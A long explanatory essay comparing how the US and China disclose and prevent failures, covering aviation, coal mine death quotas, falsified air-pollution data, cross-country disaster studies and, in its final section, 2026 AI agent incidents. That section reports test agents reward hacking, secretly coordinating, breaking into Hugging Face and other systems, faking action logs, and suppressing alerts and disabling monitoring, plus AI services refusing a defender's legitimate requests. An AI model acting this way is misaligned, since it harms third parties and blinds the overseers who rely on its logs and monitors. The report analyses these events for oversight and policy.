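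A fairer comparison would be the CAAC's treatment of a faulty Comac aircraft. In May 2019, at a safety summit held jointly by the CAAC and Comac, Li Jian, a CAAC deputy head, said that recent accidents abroad were a warning to pay more attention to the safety of Chinese-built aircraft. The Air Current, an aviation publication, noticed that this remark appeared only in the Chinese account of the meeting. The English account was a single paragraph about production, deliveries and certification.

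The American system was far better at disclosing failures than at preventing them. Congress tightened the rules on aircraft certification in 2020, and the next year Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines, to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX over Oregon because workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted the bolts meant to hold it in place.

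### The China Eastern crash

China's long run without a fatal airline crash ended on March 21, 2022. A China Eastern Boeing 737-800, an older model without MCAS, dived from about 29,000 feet into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people aboard. Searchers found both flight recorders within a week. On April 20 the CAAC published a short summary of its preliminary report, which described no problems with the aircraft, the crew's qualifications or the weather.

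In May 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, according to American officials, data from a recorder suggested that someone in the cockpit had deliberately put the aircraft into the dive. American investigators had access to the data because the aircraft was American-made. The CAAC issued brief updates on the first two anniversaries of the crash, neither of which gave a cause. It issued none on the third, although international rules call for a statement every year until the final report. The CAAC reportedly told a member of the public who had asked for information that releasing it could endanger national security and social stability.

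French investigators handled a similar disaster differently. In March 2015 a Germanwings airliner crashed in the Alps, killing 150 people. Two days later a French prosecutor announced that the co-pilot had deliberately flown it into the mountain. The final report followed within a year and included recommendations on when doctors should tell an airline that a pilot is mentally ill. Other airlines could have used the same kind of detail about the China Eastern crash if it was also deliberate, and they have even more reason to want the evidence if it was not, because they fly thousands of 737-800s. China may have shared some lessons with industry privately, but relatives of the dead have no access to those exchanges.

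### Coal mines and death quotas

Coal mining has had the largest effect on the number of lives lost. Official figures record 6,995 deaths in Chinese coal mines in 2002 and fewer than 230 in 2020. Tim Wright, a specialist on the industry, puts the fall between the early 2000s and 2020 at more than 95 percent. Output more than doubled over the same period, so deaths per million tonnes fell even faster, from nearly 5 to about 0.06. American mines took roughly half a century, from 1930 to the early 1980s, to cut annual deaths by as much. They are still several times safer per tonne than Chinese mines, partly because much American coal lies near the surface.

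Most of the improvement in coal mine safety came from closing small mines, which had the worst equipment and the least-trained workers. China had about 25,000 coal mines in 2005 and fewer than 5,000 by 2020. Local officials had often protected the small mines, and some owned shares in them until Beijing ordered officials to sell in 2005. The larger mines that survived could afford machinery and systems to drain explosive gas. In a democracy, thousands of owners might have delayed the closures in court, so coal mining supports the case for concentrated authority better than aviation does. Coal mining also shows that an industry can become much safer without strong international associations.

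From 2004, Beijing also set each province annual ceilings for accidental deaths in several categories, including coal mining, and exceeding a ceiling hurt local officials' chances of promotion. Safety work can reduce deaths, but accidents are too unpredictable for it to keep a province's total just below a particular number. If the counts were honest, about as many provinces should have finished slightly above their ceiling as slightly below it. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang (2017) found that far fewer reported totals were just above the ceiling than just below it, which suggests that officials adjusted the counts.

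The fall in deaths could still be real despite the manipulation. To invent a 95 percent fall, officials would have had to hide thousands of bodies a year from families entitled to compensation. Fisman and Wang found larger falls in provinces that also set safety incentives for city officials, though safer workplaces, bolder falsification or both could explain this. In an earlier study, they found that workers at politically connected Chinese companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at other companies. The gap was smaller where officials' promotions depended on safety. The quotas seem to have weakened the protection that connected companies enjoyed, while giving officials a new reason to falsify death counts.

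Some mine owners and officials hid whole disasters. In July 2008, weeks before the Beijing Olympics, an explosion at a mine in Yu county, Hebei province, killed 35 people. The mine's owners and local officials concealed it for 85 days, moving bodies out of the area and bribing journalists to keep quiet. American mine owners have also deceived inspectors. Before an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in 2010, its operator, Massey Energy, kept two sets of records and omitted hazards from the set it showed the government. Federal investigators reported this the following year.

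### The explosion at Liushenyu

At 7:29 p.m. on May 22, 2026, gas exploded underground at Shanxi Tongzhou Group's Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi province. By June 7 the toll was 82 dead, two missing and 128 injured, according to *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The explosion was China's deadliest mine accident in more than a decade.

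The authorities investigated officials at one level after another. *In China's coal country, party chief called to account* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the first was Zhao Yongjin, the Communist Party chief of Qinyuan county, who had inspected the mine only a few months before the explosion. In June investigators turned to the head of the county's emergency management bureau and two of its enforcement officers, and then to Zhang Heping, a deputy head of the provincial emergency department. By mid-July the region's top mine-safety official was also under investigation, for corruption, according to ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026).

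The state acknowledged the disaster but said little in its announcements about how inspectors had missed the danger. The notice about the county officials accused them of serious violations of party discipline and the law without describing what they had done. Xinhua's *Emergency official under investigation after fatal north China coal mine explosion* (2026), a two-sentence English report from the state news agency, referred only to "heavy casualties" and gave no death toll. The next day, the Hong Kong newspaper *South China Morning Post* gave the toll of 82 in its headline on the same investigation (Liang, 2026, *Chinese safety official investigated over deadly Liushenyu Coal Mine blast*).

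Severe punishment has not ended false reporting at Chinese mines. In October 2026, a week after a Shanxi court sentenced 41 people over fatal mine accidents, the state newspaper China Daily reported that two local officials had falsified the time of a mine accident at Huize (*Two officials falsified time of Huize mine accident*, 2026). Chinese rules give a mine's managers one hour to report a fatal accident, so a false time can make a late report appear to meet the deadline.

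## What studies of many countries find

Chernobyl, SARS and the Boeing 737 MAX became famous because something went badly wrong, and lessons drawn from them may not hold for less famous failures. Economists and political scientists have looked for wider patterns in the disaster records of a hundred or more countries. Several of their studies rely on EM-DAT, a database kept by a research centre in Belgium. It includes an event if at least ten people die, at least a hundred are hurt, made homeless or otherwise affected, or the government declares an emergency or appeals for foreign help. It leaves out harmless warning signs, such as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, so studies based on it can show how often disasters happen and how much harm they do, but not whether anyone foresaw them.

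### Corruption, sanctions and income

*Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters* (Yamamura, 2011) uses EM-DAT data on technological disasters, such as industrial explosions, transport accidents and building collapses, in 98 countries. Between 1984 and 2008, the more corrupt countries averaged 2.58 of these disasters a year and the less corrupt ones 1.17. Corruption could cause accidents by letting pilots and drivers buy licences they have not earned, or by leading officials to favour new construction, which offers bigger bribes, over maintenance.

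Corrupt countries also tend to be poor, so Yamamura allowed for income, population and the size of industry, and looked at changes within each country over time. An improvement of one point on a corruption scale from 0 to 6 was associated with about 9 to 12 percent fewer disasters. With a different corruption index, the figure was about 20 percent. Yamamura also tried to rule out other causes by predicting each country's corruption from its legal tradition and its share of Catholics. Some of the resulting estimates imply that a one-point improvement prevents more than three-quarters of disasters, which is hard to believe. Legal tradition may also affect safety in ways unrelated to corruption, for instance through the courts.

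The study's main weakness for comparing regimes is that it measures corruption, which exists under all of them. Only China, India and Nigeria averaged more than ten technological disasters a year. India was a democracy throughout the period and China was a one-party state, but both have very large populations.

Economic sanctions reduce companies' income, and companies may respond by spending less on safety. McLean and Whang (2020), in *Do sanctions spell disaster?*, found that accident damage rose under sanctions in non-democracies but not in democracies. They argue that elected governments have a stronger incentive to keep enforcing safety rules because voters can remove them. However, governments often impose sanctions on countries that are at war or in political crisis, and either can make factories more dangerous even without sanctions.

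The widest survey found a smaller role for politics. In *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?*, Tselios and Tompkins examined whether each of 224 countries had at least one disaster in each year from 1960 to 2016. Countries were less likely to have one as they grew richer, but for technological disasters this effect was weak and population density mattered much more. Whether the left or the right governed made no difference.

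One result was the opposite of what Tselios and Tompkins expected. Their measure of "voice and accountability" reflects free elections and a free press. When a country's score rose by one point on a scale of about five, its odds of having a disaster in a given year almost doubled. Freedom is unlikely to cause floods or explosions, and Tselios and Tompkins suspected a problem with the governance data. Another possible explanation is that more disasters are recorded in countries with a free press.

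### How underreporting distorts a comparison

Suppose two countries of the same size keep records of serious accidents for ten years. The open country has 100 accidents and records 90 of them, while the secretive country has 150 and records 75.

| | Accidents that happened | Share recorded | Accidents on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Secretive country | 150 | 50% | 75 |

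The secretive country has 50 percent more accidents but appears about 17 percent safer in the record. It would appear more dangerous than the other country only if it reported more than 60 percent of its accidents.

Comparing a country with its own past, as Yamamura did, solves part of the problem. If a government always hides half its accidents, the recorded number still rises and falls in proportion to the true one. But the comparison fails when the share it hides changes. Suppose the secretive country improves its safety, and accidents fall from 150 to 120 in the next decade, but it also begins to record 90 percent of them. Recorded accidents would then rise by 44 percent, from 75 to 108, although the true number fell by 20 percent.

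A threshold such as EM-DAT's ten deaths worsens the distortion. An official who reports nine deaths instead of eleven may remove the whole event from the database. China's coal mine death quotas gave officials a similar reason to keep the reported count just below a limit.

### Official and excess deaths from COVID-19

Researchers can estimate how much governments underreported COVID-19 deaths by comparing official counts with excess deaths. Ariel Karlinsky and Dmitry Kobak (2021) collected death registrations from 103 countries. In many of them, including most of western Europe, the two figures roughly matched. But excess deaths were many times the official count in five countries with authoritarian governments: about 13 times in Egypt, 14 in Belarus, 31 in Uzbekistan, 51 in Nicaragua and 100 in Tajikistan.

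Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper (2022) found that this gap tended to be larger in autocracies and attributed this partly to deliberate falsification. Guilhem Cassan and Milan Van Steenvoort (2021), who studied reported death rates, were less convinced by that explanation. Autocracies had reported fewer deaths than democracies, but the difference largely disappeared once they allowed for countries' characteristics before the pandemic. Autocracies may have reported fewer deaths partly because their people were younger.

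A large gap between excess deaths and the official Covid count does not prove that a government lied, because people may die at home without a test. The WHO estimated that India, a democracy, had 4.7 million excess deaths by the end of 2021, about ten times its official count. The Indian government rejected the estimate. Peru, another democracy with a large gap, more than doubled its official toll in 2021 after an expert panel reviewed the records.

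The method also depends on governments publishing how many people died of all causes. Karlinsky and Kobak had no suitable national figures from China, so their comparison leaves out the most important one-party state.

### Air monitors in Chinese cities

A Chinese reform came much closer to a controlled experiment. The central government had made local officials' careers depend partly on cleaner air, but the same officials collected and reported the pollution readings, and nobody verified them. They could leave out the dirtiest hours or write down lower numbers. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly readings on Twitter, which were usually higher than the official ones, and the public began to doubt the government's figures. The government then ordered cities to connect their monitors to a network that automatically sent each reading to the central government and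 to public websites in real time.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, found the date on which each of 123 cities automated its air monitoring, and compared readings from 654 stations just before and just after. They focused on PM10, particles of dust and soot up to 10 micrometres across. Reported PM10 immediately rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the average reading after automation, and was still higher than before up to a year later.

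The air had not become dirtier. Neither satellite measurements of haze nor readings at American consulates jumped on the same dates. The cities had also kept the same PM10 equipment. The new system required more hours of data each day, but Greenstone and colleagues calculated that this change could not explain the rise.

Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. Officials had little to gain by lowering these figures, because PM10 alone had determined a city's score on the official pollution index on more than 90 percent of days. Faulty record-keeping would probably have affected all three pollutants.

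Only some cities had falsified their data. Of the 74 with enough readings to examine separately, 33 showed a clear jump, and these tended to be poorer and more polluted. Other cities had stopped reporting for more than two months before they joined the network, which made them harder to judge.

False air pollution readings could also affect people's health. Online searches for face masks roughly tripled after monitoring was automated, which suggests that people had been protecting themselves too little. But the government publicised air pollution more at the same time, so the new readings may not have caused the whole increase.

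This study measures false reporting better than any comparison between countries because it compares each station with itself. Egypt and Sweden differ in wealth, climate, hospitals and much else, any of which could affect their death counts. A Chinese monitoring station had the same location and instrument the day before and the day after automation, and the main change was whether a local official could alter the number.

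But the study covers only China and does not show that officials elsewhere are more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and spot-checked their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied with the rules. In both countries, reporting became more honest when the people with a reason to lie lost control of the figures. China's central government made this change once it wanted accurate data, although the American embassy had helped show that the old data were wrong.

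### Natural disasters and competent government

Researchers have studied natural disasters more than technological ones. No government can prevent an earthquake, so the number of people harmed reflects how well the government prepared and responded. These studies are therefore useful evidence about correction, but they provide little evidence about whether a company will notice a fault in its own machine.

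*Gimme Shelter* (Ahlbom and Povitkina, 2016) examined the average number of people affected per disaster in 125 countries. It gave each country two scores from 0 to 10, one for democracy and one for the quality of its administration. The democracy score included how equally the country shared power and public services, and the administration score combined low corruption, respect for the law and a capable civil service.

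In their model, democracy's effect depends on the quality of the administration. Each extra point of democracy goes with about 31 percent fewer people affected where administrative quality is 8, but about 30 percent more where it is 2. The effect disappears at a score of about 4.4. It was clearly beneficial only above 6, roughly Poland's level, and clearly harmful only below 3, roughly Bangladesh's. Most of the countries scored between 3 and 6, where the study could not establish an effect in either direction.

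Ahlbom and Povitkina suggest that a badly run democracy may prepare as poorly as a badly run autocracy and then bungle the evacuation, while an autocrat who fears for the regime's legitimacy may send stronger emergency help. Their data cannot confirm this explanation. They find the pattern only when they compare different countries. When a single country became more democratic or better run, the number of people affected did not change significantly. They point out that institutions change slowly and that shelters and warning systems outlast the governments that build them. Something else about well-run democracies, such as their history or geography, could instead be what protects their people.

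The study also found that better administration did not help authoritarian countries. But its measure of democracy did not cover Singapore, Qatar, Bahrain or Kuwait, which are among the best-run authoritarian states, so this finding is weaker than the one about democracies.

In a newer study, *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding*, Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues (2025) relied less on governments to report the hazard itself, because they used satellite maps of floods between 2000 and 2018. They counted a flood once for each country it reached, which gave 2,225 cases. Their model accounted for the severity of each flood, the number of people in its path and the wealth of the area. They fitted it to floods up to 2014 and tested how well it predicted deaths in the 311 later cases.

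Recent armed conflict was the most consistent political predictor of flood deaths. Accountable and effective government also predicted fewer deaths, though the effect was much smaller in typical floods than in the rare ones that kill large numbers. When Vesco and colleagues gave every country the political scores of New Zealand, which is democratic, peaceful and well governed, the predicted average fell from about 93 deaths per flood to about 48. Changing only one of their six political measures at a time reduced the average by 4 to 48 percent.

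These predictions come from a model and do not measure what would happen if a country changed its government. The death counts come largely from news reports and official sources, which are less reliable in closed societies. If those societies hide deaths, the study underestimates the benefit of openness. More than half of the floods crossed a border, and for these the researchers had to divide the deaths between countries according to how many people each had in the flooded area.

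Bangladesh shows how hard it is to label a country's institutions. *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* (2025), by the same researchers, attributes the country's sharp fall in flood deaths to "capable and accountable institutions", but the Gothenburg study uses Bangladesh as its example of low administrative quality. A government can evidently learn to evacuate people from cyclones even if much of its administration remains poor.

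### What American voters reward

The political scientist David Stasavage warned that democratic voters seem to overlook prevention. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, using county results from the American presidential elections of 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the federal government had spent more on disaster relief, but made no measurable gain where it had spent more on preparing for disasters.

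They also estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. The figure is uncertain because it depends on which disasters happened to strike, but preparation would still be worth the money at a third of that return. The federal government nevertheless spent more than ten times as much on relief as on preparation. A president who funds a flood wall may have left office before the next flood, and voters rarely notice when preparation prevents a disaster.

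This is a weakness of elections, but Healy and Malhotra did not study any autocracies, so their work cannot show that unelected rulers plan further ahead. Rulers who do not depend on elections can also treat preparation as expendable. *Economic Sanctions and Government Spending Adjustments* (McLean and Whang, 2021) found that governments under sanctions cut spending on disaster preparedness because it was a low political priority, and economic damage from disasters then increased.

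### Applying the averages to the United States and China

An average across a hundred countries is a poor predictor of how any one of them will fare. In the Gothenburg study, democracy on its own accounted for 31 percent of the variation between countries in how many people a disaster affected, so countries with similar democracy scores could still differ greatly.

The United States and China are also unusual cases. Tselios and Tompkins used a method that leaves out any country whose outcome is the same every year. Both countries have natural disasters every year, so they probably did not affect the finding about press freedom and disasters of all kinds. Armed conflict was the strongest political factor in the flood study, but neither country has had a civil war in recent decades.

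The Gothenburg results suggest that the United States should benefit from democracy because its administration scores well. They also suggest that China should gain little from competent administration, which is hard to reconcile with its aviation safety record. A country with a favourable average can still handle a particular disaster badly. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, local preparations were poor and different levels of government failed to communicate.

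The evidence on honest reporting is more useful than the accident studies because the air monitor study examined Chinese officials directly. It gives good reason to distrust a figure that a Chinese official's career depends on, unless an instrument or an outsider can check it. The accident studies cannot establish which country has safer industries, because they find that wealth, corruption and administrative competence matter alongside regime type, and they rely on records that secretive governments can falsify.

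## Early signs of AI misalignment in the United States

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a long task by itself. OpenAI had told these agents to hack test programs, not another company. The break-in hurt nobody, so it resembles the stuck valve at Davis-Besse more than the explosion at Chernobyl. Unlike those two cases, it was still unresolved in early December. No court had ruled on California's lawsuit against OpenAI, and much of what the public knew came from the company itself.

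### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular weakness, and was supposed to work alone and without internet access. For the test, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

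Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing these events. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported in late August that many agents had received problems with no solution and had begun looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They divided up the work, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

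In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out the answers by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that an automatic grader would read the record of their work and reject an answer they had reached the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so their answers would have passed.

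Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. A few declined to take part, but over 90 percent of those using the message board at the height of the attack joined in. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked entries. All the fakes they found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the grader rather than people.

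OpenAI classifies the cheating as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI's boat-racing system also did this, but it could not affect anything outside its game.

### Who noticed and who was told

OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks. In late May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents taking the ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

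On July 4, the agents' activity crashed a piece of company software. The next day, investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the software offline, reported a security flaw to its manufacturer and restarted the tests on July 7. The people leading the response either did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance. Agents were exchanging messages again a day after the restart.

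The people who saw the first signs were not the ones deciding whether to restart the tests, a separation that also existed at Babcock & Wilcox. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI conceded that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. It often uses AI systems to check its models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is for the monitoring system it had by late August, which may be better than the one it had in July.

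Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to detect the attack. Its security software, which uses AI, flagged the intrusion, and the company locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Commercial AI services then blocked its requests for help analysing the attack, because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16 and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible.

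OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on its research computers, where agents had gained administrator access. The day after, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21, five days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

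OpenAI therefore told the public about a day after it made the connection, faster than almost any government or company in the historical cases. However, it could hardly have kept the secret, because Hugging Face's own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The events of May and June are a better test of OpenAI's openness, because no outsider had noticed them. OpenAI did not disclose these until August, when it was already under pressure to explain the attack. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to publish more, after Hugging Face had released a 23-page report and OpenAI had added only a short update to its statement.

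### The limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues were OpenAI's guests and, unlike the Kemeny Commission after Three Mile Island, had no power to question anyone under oath. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, which did not include whether the company's safeguards or response had been adequate. OpenAI also chose the period to examine, June 26 to July 13, which excluded both the first sighting in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

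OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators stated that they had disclosed any removals important to their conclusions. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' work, most of them with small gaps, and twice invited them back to examine more data. METR took no payment. But the investigators could not run the research model that had led the attack. The records were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

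METR wants future investigators to have much more access. According to The Decoder, they could run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also called it a warning shot.

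### Break-ins by other companies' models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

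*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic's own assessment, judged that the behaviour was misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic could have blamed the configuration error alone, which would have been more flattering to the company.

| Incident | How the public learned of it |
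|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI its own part on July 21 |
| An unreleased OpenAI model leaves its test environment and posts to GitHub, a site for sharing code | OpenAI disclosed it on July 20 |
| Claude models break into outside systems, in four incidents | Anthropic disclosed them from July 30 to September 9 |
| Another incident involving Claude | British government testers reported it |
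| A Meta model breaks into another company | CNN reported it in August, and Meta confirmed it |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | The *Indian Express* reported it in September, and Google confirmed it |
| More than 80 losses of control at OpenAI, most of them undisclosed | California alleged this in its lawsuit in November |

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that, in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed such failures. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents within two months. The number of disclosures in July therefore partly reflected which companies were willing to disclose failures, and it would have been a misleading measure of whose models were the most dangerous. The same bias affects comparisons between open and secretive countries.

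### What the law required

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on January 1, 2026, but it did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Developers must tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but the term mainly covers events that kill, injure or cause a catastrophe. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

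Rules that apply only after someone is injured miss most warning signs. The EM-DAT disaster database has the same gap because it leaves out harmless failures. Even when a company must report, it reports to officials, and the law exempts these reports from public records requests. No law requires an AI company to tell the public that its model hacked another company, although California requires the hacked company to disclose that it lost people's data.

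SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. In February, Tyler Johnston's watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking this rule, which OpenAI denied. Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a low standard because each company chooses its own plan. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work is not done. The governor had vetoed his earlier bill, and Wiener softened this one after the industry objected.

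New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, but does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore volunteered most of what they published about their models' break-ins, and OpenAI also chose to let in the outside researchers. Both companies had reasons to be open besides public spirit, including the risk of lawsuits and the chance that a victim would go public first. The law had more influence after July, when state officials began to demand documents.

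### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued the company. He argued that its poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

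California's most serious new allegation is that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but had told the public about only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) gives the public figure as 28 and also reports allegations that agents broke into government agencies, schools and small businesses.

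These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and the listed incidents could range from a stray message to a serious break-in. If the figures are right, the public had already heard of about a third of the incidents, and learned of the rest because a state official had the power to demand answers.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

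Bonta sued under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. The unfair business practices law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both of the OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted each person misled. Bonta is also asking the court to make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations and to order changes in how it works, which could matter more than the penalties.

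Bonta is a Democrat, but Republicans have also acted. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led a group of 16 states that ordered OpenAI to preserve its records for possible lawsuits, according to Forkast. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, wrongly says that OpenAI had released the experimental model, which actually escaped during an internal test.

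### Employees who speak up

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

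Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule while doing what they thought their work required. If so, it matters whether the rule was reasonable and the punishment fair. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. It does not mention private evaluators such as METR, so it may not protect an employee who reports to one.

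The three could at least tell their story to a national news agency within days, without the police reprimand that Li Wenliang received in Wuhan. But an employee deciding whether to report a concern may think mainly about losing their job, and American employers can threaten to fire people just as Chinese ones can.

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it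 safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, so they cannot check these fears. But the report gave them a reason to ask questions while the models were still unreleased. By contrast, newspapers reported the lost warnings at Babcock & Wilcox only after the Three Mile Island accident.

### Delays and outside evaluators

After the July break-in, OpenAI shut down the research model behind it and paused part of the training of models it did plan to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires AI monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, a severe alert like the one on June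 27 might have stopped the test.

These changes rely on monitoring that agents may learn to defeat. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's report from early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra compares well with Boeing's decision to keep selling the 737 MAX after its own test pilot had found a catastrophic failure in a simulator. But OpenAI itself set the standard, ran the tests and decided when a model had passed.

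On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

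Both companies have also let outside evaluators work inside them. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot block their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire let them publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI announced these agreements on the day California sued it, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026).

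The nearest equivalent to the AI evaluators in nuclear power is the resident inspector, whom the NRC placed at every American plant after Three Mile Island. A plant's owner cannot send the inspector away. The AI evaluators know the technology well, but they have no power to stop a test, and no law requires AI companies to keep them.

### Bills in Congress

No federal agency has the job of approving or halting the training of AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the policy newsletter Transformer, compares three major proposals by members of Congress to create one. None had become law by December 4. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

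Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

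Requiring approval before release would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that led it. Government evaluators inside the company might have learned about the message board in May, but only if someone on the team that saw it had told them.

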